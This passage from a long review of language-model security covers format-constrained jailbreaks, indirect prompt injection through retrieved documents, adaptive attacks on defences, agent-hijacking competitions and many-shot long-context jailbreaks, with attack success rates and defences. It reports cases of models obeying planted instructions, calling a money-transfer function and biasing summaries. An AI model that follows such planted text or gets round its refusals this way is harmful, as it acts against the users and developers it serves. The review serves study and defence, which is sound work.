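| Python code only | GPT-OSS-120B | 14.8% | 66.3% |
| Python code only | MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 85.5% |
| Python code only | Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 63.4% |

The grammar raised Llama 3 8B's compliance only a little, perhaps because the model already complied with most plain requests. The other three models in the Python rows complied much more often with it than without it. These rates include programs that carried out only part of the request. GPT-5's rate rose from 26% to 44% under a stricter count that required the program to do what the request asked.

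GPT-5's results suggest that blocking refusals isn't the only reason these attacks work. The model complied with 55.5% of the requests under the Python grammar, which leaves no place for an ordinary written refusal, but with 96% of AdvBench requests under the split attack, which has free-text fields. If blocking refusals were the only reason, I'd expect the code-only format to have the higher rate. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the gap, because the benchmarks and judges differ and working malware is harder to write than a list of instructions.

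 Still, hiding the request and forcing the model to begin agreeably may matter at least as much as blocking its refusals.

Even the Python grammar leaves a model some ways to refuse. It can decline in a comment or write a program that does nothing. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often did the latter by answering with `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid `pass`, GPT-5's rate rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. An attacker who controls the format can forbid any refusal that always takes the same form.

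### Can training stop the attack?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a model's internal safety training alone can't stop their attack, because the attack acts on the decoding process. For a field with one permitted value, this follows from the formula, because the model will write that value however strongly it was trained not to. But the harmful details come later, in free-text fields that the model fills in itself, and training could teach it to decline there.

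Standard training seldom has that effect. The simpler attack succeeded on at least 95.8% of AdvBench requests with each of nine models. The researchers also measured token probabilities in one of the nine, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. In plain chat, the probability that it refused a harmful request was nearly 100%. Requiring JSON cut this by about half. Fixing the request in the format eliminated direct refusals, but harmless continuations remained very likely until the researchers added a system prompt. So the training still had some influence on what the model wrote after the forced text, but not enough to resist the added system prompt.

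An earlier test found more resistance. Within hours of OpenAI's launch of the feature, researchers at Robust Intelligence, a security firm that is now part of Cisco, tried a schema that asks for each step of an answer to start with set words. Cisco's *Bypassing OpenAI's Structured Outputs* reports that this raised harmful responses on the SORRY-Bench benchmark from 12.4% to 52.9%, while the unnamed model still refused 30.2% of requests. In the published example, the schema only describes the required opening, and the client's program checks for it afterwards. The model may therefore have followed the description without the mask forcing it to.

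More direct evidence comes from a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model so that internal states associated with harmful text no longer lead to a coherent harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B with and without it on 50 AdvBench requests:

| Attack | Standard model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based jailbreak only | 82% | 6% |
| Request fixed in the format | 84% | 32% |
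| Request split between prompt and format | 24% | 14% |
| Prompt-based jailbreak plus request fixed in the format | 94% | 78% |

Training alone cut the success of the simpler format attack by more than half, and ordinary structured output still matched its schema about as often as before. The split attack is uninformative here, because the small model often failed to put the request back together even without the defence. The strongest support for the researchers' claim is in the last row, where an attacker who combined both methods still succeeded on 39 of the 50 requests. But this shows the limits of only one training method on one small model, and circuit breakers weren't designed for constrained decoding.

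Zhang, Lu and Li designed a training method for cases where the format rules out a written refusal. They first tried ordinary refusal training, which taught three small open models to prefer a written refusal over harmful code. They then tried training that also taught the models to prefer unrelated, harmless code over harmful code. The figures below are average success rates over two benchmarks, with the Python grammar enforced.

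| Model | No extra training | Refusal training | Harmless-code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Refusal training worked far better when the models could answer in prose. With no grammar, it cut the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 28.4% to 5.4%, but almost none of that protection remained when a grammar forced the model to write code. Training the models to respond with harmless code still worked under a grammar. They had learned from varied snippets, so an attacker could not defeat the training by banning a single harmless answer such as `pass`. Even when another model revised the grammar for up to ten rounds to rule out the harmless answers, success rates stayed below 13%.

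The claim by Zhang and colleagues is therefore too broad. Training a model only to refuse in prose gives weak protection when the format excludes prose, but training it to stay harmless within the format can work. This may not carry over to the largest models or to free-text fields, since Zhang, Lu and Li tested it only on code and on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training also reduced the share of ordinary programming problems that Llama 3 8B solved on the first try from 53.7% to 46.9%. If a model trained this way mistakes an honest request for a malicious one, the developer gets irrelevant code with no explanation.

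### A refusal outside the schema

Providers can avoid that confusion by reporting refusals separately from the data. OpenAI promised in its launch announcement that models could still refuse unsafe requests. The API puts refusals in a field called `refusal` because, according to the company's guide, they don't necessarily follow the client's schema. The developer's program can check that field before it looks for the data. A separate status value shows that a content filter cut the response short.

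Anthropic also signals refusals separately from the text. When a Claude model refuses, the API returns a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so developers who check only for errors would miss it.

In the three-token example, reserving a way to refuse means always permitting "decline", whatever the client's format says, so the model still chooses it 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend refusal tokens that no client can mask. But this helps only if the model or a filter recognises the request as harmful. OpenAI's feature had a refusal field from the start, and the split attack still succeeded on nearly every request to GPT-4o.

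Developers can also give the model ways to decline within the format. OpenAI advises them to tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. Its schemas require every field to be present, but a developer can allow a field to be `null`, meaning it has no value. These measures mostly prevent the model from inventing data to fill a required field. They also help an honest developer whose end users send harmful requests, but an attacker who calls the API directly will leave them out. The same applies to the apology that Wu's team allowed in function arguments.

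### Responses from providers and attempts to reproduce the results

Robust Intelligence reported its findings to OpenAI and was waiting for a reply when it published. Zhang and colleagues notified OpenAI and Google in early 2025. They also told the maintainers of XGrammar, an open-source tool for constrained decoding, who acknowledged the vulnerability. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI or Google had changed internally.

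The study by Zhang and colleagues has a "Results Reproduced" badge from the Association for Computing Machinery. The badge supports the reported numbers, but it is weaker evidence than a replication by another team with its own attack, requests and judge. The Python experiments come closest to such a replication, confirming that format constraints can increase harmful output on other models, but they don't test the split attack.

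Zhang and colleagues left Claude out because Anthropic's API didn't offer constrained decoding with a JSON schema at the time. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced this feature's public beta in November 2025 and general availability in February 2026, and it now covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5. The two studies report no results for Claude with either the split attack or the Python grammar.

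## Retrieval: when documents carry instructions

Function schemas and format rules come from the API client, but documents often come from somebody else. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its contracts or holiday policy has to put the relevant text into the model's input. Including every document each time would be slow and expensive, so many applications search a document store and insert only the passages related to the question. Developers call this step *retrieval* and the whole arrangement *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

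### From the document store to the model's input

A typical system works in four steps:

1. The software splits each document into passages, often about a paragraph long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions.
3. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by their similarity to it.
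4. The software inserts the top few passages into the language model's input, next to the question.

OpenAI's version for GPT-4 assistants did the first two steps automatically when someone uploaded a file. A common measure of similarity between a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

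which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a staff handbook has four passages, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the one about travel bookings. In this simplified example, each text's vector has two numbers, the first for how much the text concerns time off and the second for how much it concerns money. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The travel bookings passage has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a question about annual leave has (0.96, 0.28), and a question about reclaiming a train fare has (0.28, 0.96). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For the travel bookings passage and the train fare question, it is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94.

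| Passage | Vector | Question about leave | Question about a train fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual leave | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Sick pay | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Travel bookings, with the planted instruction | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Expense claims | (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

If the software inserts the top two passages, the employee who asks about leave is safe because the planted instruction doesn't reach the model, but the employee who asks about the train fare is exposed to it. If the software inserts three, the instruction reaches the model in both cases. So an attacker has to write a passage that ranks highly for questions people will ask, and then get the model to follow the instruction in it.

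### Planted instructions in GPT-4 assistants

Pelrine and colleagues saw this dependence on ranking in practice. The line that made their assistant squawk worked wherever they put it in the Wikipedia article, as long as they asked for a summary of the whole article or the part containing the line. When they asked about a different section, the search didn't return the line, and the assistant didn't follow it.

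The researchers also planted a subtler instruction in the same article, which was about Hillary Clinton. The instruction was to describe her negatively without revealing that the assistant had been told to do so. The summary called her a polarizing figure and mentioned scepticism about her religious views, though the article mentions no such scepticism. In another test, a file contained an instruction to call a function that could transfer any amount of money to any bank account. The researchers asked only for a summary of the file, but the assistant called the function.

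These demonstrations show that each attack could work on GPT-4 in 2023, but the researchers didn't measure how often. *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, a blog post by Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) about the work, adds a scenario in which an attacker hides the instruction from human readers by making it the same colour as the page. The experiment didn't include this step, since the researchers uploaded the article as a plain text file.

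An assistant can also give misleading answers about an unaltered document. The team left the article unchanged and put the bias in the developer's system message instead. The assistant told a user who believed in climate change that Clinton did not, citing her opposition to the Keystone XL pipeline. When another user called climate change a hoax, it cited the same opposition as proof that she took the problem seriously.

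Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues had named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on other systems earlier in 2023. A planted passage does not need to contain an instruction. In *corpus poisoning*, an attacker adds false or harmful documents to the store, and the model repeats their content because it is following the developer's instruction to answer from the documents.

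In all these cases the user is the victim. But a document can also help the user get something the model would otherwise refuse to supply. And retrieval may weaken refusals even when nobody has planted anything in the documents.

### Harmless documents and refusals

A model can give more unsafe answers when it draws on Wikipedia than when it answers from memory. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. The documents for each question were the five best matches among some 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia, found using BM25, a standard search method that compares words rather than vectors. Llama Guard 2 classified the answers. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, with large increases in unsafe answers.

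The unsafe answers might come from Wikipedia itself, which has articles on famous malware, for example, but An and colleagues found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs. They then calculated how often models gave unsafe answers with sets that contained harmful answers and with sets that didn't.

| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
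|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were rare. Llama 3 8B's overall rate was

$$0.947\times 7.9\% + 0.053\times 31.5\% \approx 9.2\%,$$

and about 82% of those unsafe answers came with documents judged safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. Gemma seems to have become slightly safer with safe documents, but it was also bad at using them. It refused 22% of *harmless* questions in a separate test, so some of its caution was probably just failure to find the answer.

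The researchers read a sample of cases where the documents were safe but the answer was not, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, as when it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added harmful details from memory, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that refusal training covers bare questions, and that a request to summarise sources is different enough that the training doesn't apply. Wu's team gave a similar explanation for function arguments, and neither explanation has been tested.

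There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The prompts with and without documents also had different instructions. And the researchers called a paragraph unsafe only if two models both flagged it, so some of the "safe" paragraphs may have contained the answer to a harmful question in dry, encyclopaedic prose that didn't sound harmful, although a manual check of a sample supported the labels.

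*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controls the documents more tightly. It tests five small open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia, and gives them the documents directly so that poor search results can't hide the effect. Each question comes with no documents, a set that includes the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly. Because the questions are harmful, a lower figure is better.

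| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The researchers also used three classifiers to label responses as harmful or not, and took the majority label. With documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so. Phi was slightly worse and Qwen clearly worse. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, but when it was given related documents, its response noted that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one from memory. This is the second pattern that An and colleagues described.

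Harmless documents weaken refusals in some models, but the effect is less general than the 2025 results suggested. The low figures for random documents are also less reassuring than they look, because many of those refusals stated only that the documents didn't contain the information. A model that declines for that reason may not have detected that the question was dangerous.

### Users who bring their own documents

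The "answer included" column is the closest of these results to the case of a user who uploads documents to get around a refusal. All five models were far more likely to give a dangerous answer when a document contained it than when they had to answer from memory. Llama 3.1 8B went from 6.4% to 41.3%.

However, this evidence is indirect, because the researchers chose the documents and no attacker tried to make them persuasive. More importantly, a user who uploads the page already has the answer. The model could still help them with it, for example by explaining a hard step or combining several sources into a plan, but the benchmark doesn't measure that. It also omits commercial models, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected that sending the questions would break the providers' terms of service.

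An API client can also paste the same text directly into a message. Retrieval therefore helps this attacker only if the model trusts retrieved text more than a user's message. Pelrine's team tried a jailbreak that relied on such extra trust, and it failed. An and colleagues found that retrieval can hinder an attacker. Jailbreak prompts that they had optimised against a model without documents stopped working once the model had them. Optimising with the documents in place helped, but rewording a prompt can change which documents are retrieved, and therefore the input the attacker is optimising against.

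### Teaching a model that documents give no orders

To protect users from planted instructions, developers can train the model to rank sources of instructions by authority, as Wallace and colleagues proposed, with retrieved passages at the bottom alongside tool results. The model should use these passages as information but give no authority to any instructions in them. A training example might pair a user's request for a summary with a document that contains a different instruction, and the training would reward the model for writing an ordinary summary.

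The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a current training recipe of this general kind. In one exercise, the constraints on the answer appear in the developer's message in 70% of cases and in the user's message in the rest, which trains the model to follow both. Another adds prompt injections to tool-use tasks, and the judge that scores the model is told which unsafe action to watch for.

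It is hard to teach a model to distinguish information from orders. An employee who asks how to reclaim a train fare wants the assistant to pass on the handbook's instructions. If the handbook requires a form for every claim, a helpful agent may fill it in. The model therefore can't ignore everything phrased as a requirement, and an attacker can present a malicious step as another requirement of the user's task.

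Ranking also does nothing about false information. A poisoned passage that misstates a drug's safe dose gives no order for the model to disobey.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test such training with fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent ordinary tasks and puts prewritten injections into the tool results. On this test, a model with a defence called Meta SecAlign followed the injections only 2% of the time.

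Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such a figure is weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack. They built attacks that repeatedly try new wordings and keep those that work. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign in the same setting. Against StruQ, another method that trains models to separate instructions from data, they succeeded in every case tried, mostly with text that posed as a system message. Ye and colleagues found this weakness inside models, which identify a passage's role partly by its style.

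Defences based on prompting did no better than those based on training. One marks trusted text with special delimiters, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack was worded as a prerequisite for the user's task, so repeating the request didn't help.

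Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacker's computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. The 96% therefore doesn't predict how often a stranger's email will hijack an assistant. Someone who plants a document in the real world may get one try and never learn whether it worked. But they can often test attacks on a copy of the model first, and attacks that work on one model frequently work on others.

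### Competitions and current models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to break AI systems. Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests, ran it in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every behaviour the organisers tested.

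Attacks placed in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. When the goal was to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and they may have planted text mainly where they expected it to work. But attacks in outside data succeeded more often in all three categories where both methods were available.

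A follow-up competition tested only attacks through outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates across 13 models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 27%, because the scenarios were new and, in most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent did the damage and left no trace of it in its final reply.

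The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Attempts include attacks that participants tried but decided not to submit for judging after seeing the response.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants.

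Other 2026 measurements show how much the result depends on the model and the attack:

- *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections into agents, reports that they compromised 19.6% of runs on average, according to a model judge. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5, at 12.6% against 26.3%, but the small GPT-5-Nano did better than either, at 8.4%.
- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests injections in the technical documents from which models write compliance paperwork. Success ranged from 10.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

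The averages don't show how much attacks disrupt the user's tasks or how success varies by type of attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a compromise rate of just 8.4% in *INFUSE*, but its score on the user's tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so a planted document can disrupt an agent's work without taking control of it. In the compliance tests, attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while falsification always succeeded. That would fit the limit on ranking described above, since a model can learn to ignore certain instructions and still accept false information.

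*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks people devised in Gray Swan's arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this is another fixed test, because it replays old attacks on new models. When the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, set a group of AI agents to search for new injections, even models that had looked robust in the arena followed instructions in tool results. Every target resisted less when the attacking model was more capable. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, resisted very little.

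The attackers in this study aimed for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs after booking a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals deliberately, because a model might refuse to transfer money simply because transfers look dangerous, even if it hasn't learned who is entitled to give it orders. The results therefore don't show how often the same models would take a harmful action, though the researchers argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps to cause harm. They also switched off the protections Google adds to Gemini in its products, so the results apply only to the model itself.

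## Long context: many examples and sheer length

Retrieval systems select a few passages partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, counted in tokens, is the model's *context window*. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a year later some models could take a million tokens, or several long novels. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) lists a window of two million tokens for xAI's Grok 4 Fast, compared with about 2,000 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

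With a large context window, a developer can give the model a whole codebase or a year of correspondence. An attacker can use the same space to put a lot of text before a harmful request, either worked examples of the answers they want or filler.

### Hundreds of invented answers

Models can pick up a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and call each example a *shot*. If a client lists ten English words with their French translations and then adds an eleventh English word, the model will usually translate it, even without an instruction to do so.

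In-context learning also works for behaviour that the provider has trained the model to avoid. The client in the detective-novel example wrote a history in which the model had already revealed two endings. Two shots seldom work against a well-trained model, but hundreds may. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this in four steps:

1. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of harmful questions and answers.
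2. They shuffled these pairs.
3. They formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the model under attack.
4. They added the question they really wanted answered, and sent everything as one prompt.

The basic attack needs API access to supply this invented history. The researchers tried it on three kinds of task:

| Task | Final question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | A request involving violence or hatred, deception, discrimination, or regulated goods and services | A harmful answer |
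| Malevolent personality | A yes-or-no question about traits such as psychopathy | The malevolent answer |
| Insults | A harmless question | An insulting answer |

Against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five shots and worked consistently with 256. For the malicious uses, the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. On the other two tasks, the model adopted the bad behaviour almost completely.

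The team compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions, and about 128 shots were enough to get wrong answers from all five. But answering a yes-or-no question wrongly is very different from explaining how to build a weapon, and the evidence that many shots can extract harmful instructions comes mainly from Claude 2.0. Part of the team also repeated the attack on that model with separate code and a public benchmark, HarmBench, where it succeeded more often than any other jailbreak tested.

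### How success grows with the number of shots

Success rates say little while an attack nearly always fails, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful response. They took the logarithm of this probability and reversed its sign. The result is 0 for a response the model is certain to give and about 4.6 for one with a 1% chance. Lower values are better for the attacker. As the number of shots grew, the average followed a power law:

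$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ shots})\right]=C\,n^{-a}+K.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the harmful response, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test questions, and $n$ is the number of shots. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds shots. $K$ is the lower limit that the curve approaches.

If $a$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 0, the value is $C/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of shots halves it. The table shows an invented model with $C=8$, and the same model after a defence doubles $C$ to 16. The percentages are the probabilities corresponding to each value.

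| Shots | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (1.8%) | 8 (0.03%) |
| 16 | 2 (14%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| 64 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) |

The defence helps at every length, but an attacker can cancel it by using four times as many shots. In general, when $K$ is 0, multiplying $C$ by $r$ forces the attacker to use $r^{1/a}$ times as many shots. This could be enough to stop an attack if the context window is small. For example, if an attack needs 256 shots and the window holds 500, quadrupling the requirement puts the attack out of reach until the provider enlarges the window. Combining the attack with another jailbreak can also undo the gain. Anil and colleagues found that adding a known jailbreak to each example made harmful answers more likely at every length they tried.

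A lasting defence would have to bring $a$ close to zero, so that extra shots stopped helping, or raise $K$. For example, $K=4$ would cap the corresponding probability at 1.8%.

Larger models may be more vulnerable. When the team attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer shots. In the invented example, an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5 would let the attacker cancel the doubling of $C$ with only twice as many shots.

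The researchers also found power laws in harmless in-context learning when they gave models increasing numbers of examples from six ordinary tests of reasoning and general knowledge. They took this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, it may be hard to prevent the attack without damaging ordinary in-context learning. The similarity is suggestive, but two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons.

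The curve also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the value for Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as they added harmful examples, as a power law would predict, but the model's answers stayed almost entirely harmless across most of the range.

### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve as models went through ordinary safety training, both supervised (imitating good answers) and by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Training raised $C$ but did not lower $a$. They then trained models specifically on the attack, using prompts of up to ten shots paired with harmless responses, and tested the supervised version with up to 30 shots. Again, attackers needed more shots, but each additional shot helped them about as much as before.

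In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.) They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations in which it either responded properly after a series of bad examples or continued a normal conversation. The examples used the model's real role markers in half of the attacks and imitations in the rest, as an attacker would have to if the provider stripped real markers out of the client's text. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judges, rated the model's responses appropriate after 48 shots, or 28 for the third set of questions.

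| Test set | Original, real markers | Original, imitation markers | Trained, real markers | Trained, imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Stripping the real markers was enough to stop the attack on harmful questions, perhaps because this small model couldn't make sense of unfamiliar markers. On Claude 2.0, by contrast, Anil and colleagues had found that relabelling the speakers seemed to make the attack more effective. Stripping also doesn't cover histories that clients write themselves, because the provider's software adds real markers to each turn they submit.

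Unlike Anil's team in 2024, Ackerman and Panickssery found that, after training, additional shots no longer made the bad response more likely on three of the four sets. They credit the imitation markers in their training data, but the length of the test attacks relative to those in training may matter as much. Anil's team tested attacks up to three times as long as those in its targeted training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested on at most 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest in training.

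On the first set of harmful questions, the model still became more vulnerable as the number of shots increased, even after training. The researchers projected that it would start to fail at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times its context window. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, so the projected failure point is well inside the window and an experiment could check it.

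The training did little damage to the model's other behaviour. The model still learned an artificial task from examples alone and became less likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. But in direct comparisons on ordinary long conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies. More recent work on defences includes *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026).

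### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A provider can also modify the client's prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two such changes against a 205-shot attack from the deception category, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt cut the success rate only to 54%. Adding written warnings before and after the prompt that someone might be trying to jailbreak the model cut it to 2%.

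It makes sense that a handful of refusals would do little against 205 examples of compliance. The warnings work differently because they describe the purpose of the examples. But the provider itself would have to insert the text, as with the apology that Wu's team allowed in function arguments.

The 2% figure covers only one category of request and an attack that nobody had rewritten to get past the warnings. The researchers also left open how much the warnings would interfere with honest requests, such as a developer's prompt with 200 legitimate examples that the model might mistake for an attack. Anthropic said at the time that it had some mitigations in place and was studying how this kind of defence affects its models' usefulness.

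### Do the examples teach, or does length weaken refusal?

Many-shot prompts could work because they contain many examples or because they are very long. If the examples teach the model to comply, the model should copy whatever behavior they show. If length itself weakens refusal, any long text should work too, such as a novel or meaningless text.

Two results from Anil's team suggest that the examples teach the model a behaviour rather than just weakening its refusals. The first comes from the insults task. Its questions are harmless, so a model that had only become worse at refusing would answer them politely. The model must have learned to be rude from the examples. Llama 3.1 8B did so within about 8,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

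The second comes from changing the topics of the examples. When the final question was about deception, examples taken only from the discrimination category failed, but the same number from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. If length were the whole explanation, the narrow set should have worked too. The result also means that attackers don't need to know anything about the subject they are asking about.

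Kim and colleagues argue for length. They tested six models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 harmful questions, mostly with a separate jailbreak instruction at the start of the prompt. To separate length from the number of examples, they built sets of short, medium and long examples and used different numbers of each. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Harmful examples | Approximate total length | Success rate |
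|---|---|---|
| 128 short | 8,000 tokens | 2% |
| 128 medium | 32,000 tokens | 4% |
| 128 long | 128,000 tokens | 92% |
| 512 medium | 128,000 tokens | 87% |
| 2,048 short | 128,000 tokens | 64% |

For this model, total length mattered more than the number of examples, but success rose suddenly. With the medium examples, it was still only 7% at half the full length, then jumped to 87%. This could mean that the model stops working properly near the end of its context window, as the jump doesn't look like slow learning from examples.

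The researchers then replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, essays and dummy Latin text. They report that these replacements often worked as well or better, particularly on Llama models. They conclude that length is the main factor, but their detailed figures support a weaker claim. The table shows success rates with 512 examples, which nearly fill a window of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Harmful examples, ordinary instruction | Harmful examples, jailbreak instruction | Harmless examples, jailbreak instruction |
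|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 87% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22% | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 85% | 33% |

Four of the six models resisted most requests even at full length. The content of the examples still mattered in the other two, where harmful examples worked more often than harmless ones, and more than twice as often on Llama 3.1 70B.

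Neither account easily explains the results for Llama 3.1 70B at shorter lengths. With the jailbreak instruction and no examples, the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Adding one harmless example raised this to 83%. The rate was near 90% with eight examples, fell to zero with 256, and recovered to 33% with 512. One example of about 250 tokens adds little length, and it doesn't show the model complying with a harmful request. Perhaps the model treats the final question as routine once it has seen an ordinary question answered, but the experiment doesn't test this.

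The researchers also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model whose filter they could switch off. Repeating one harmless example 512 times cut the attack's success rate from 13% to 3%, so in this case more filler made the model safer.

Comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant may help explain why the studies disagree. Before that training, harmful examples made the model more harmful and harmless ones did not, as the teaching explanation predicts. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to prompts with harmless ones. Safety training may have taught newer models to recognise a long list of bad answers without making their refusals robust in other unusual contexts.

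Teaching by example better explains what Anil's team saw in Claude 2.0. The evidence that length alone weakens refusal is less convincing, because every test with harmless text on the six models included a jailbreak instruction. The judge also mainly scored whether a model accepted or rejected the request, so a confused model that agreed to help and then wrote something useless could count as a successful attack.

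### Padding an agent's input

Hadeliya and colleagues removed both the jailbreak instruction and the examples of compliance. They gave agents tasks from the easiest version of *AgentHarm*, which includes hints and detailed instructions, and in most tests added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They also ran harmless versions of the tasks, which show whether an agent can still do the work. The table gives their results with random tokens placed after the task.

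| Model | Advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
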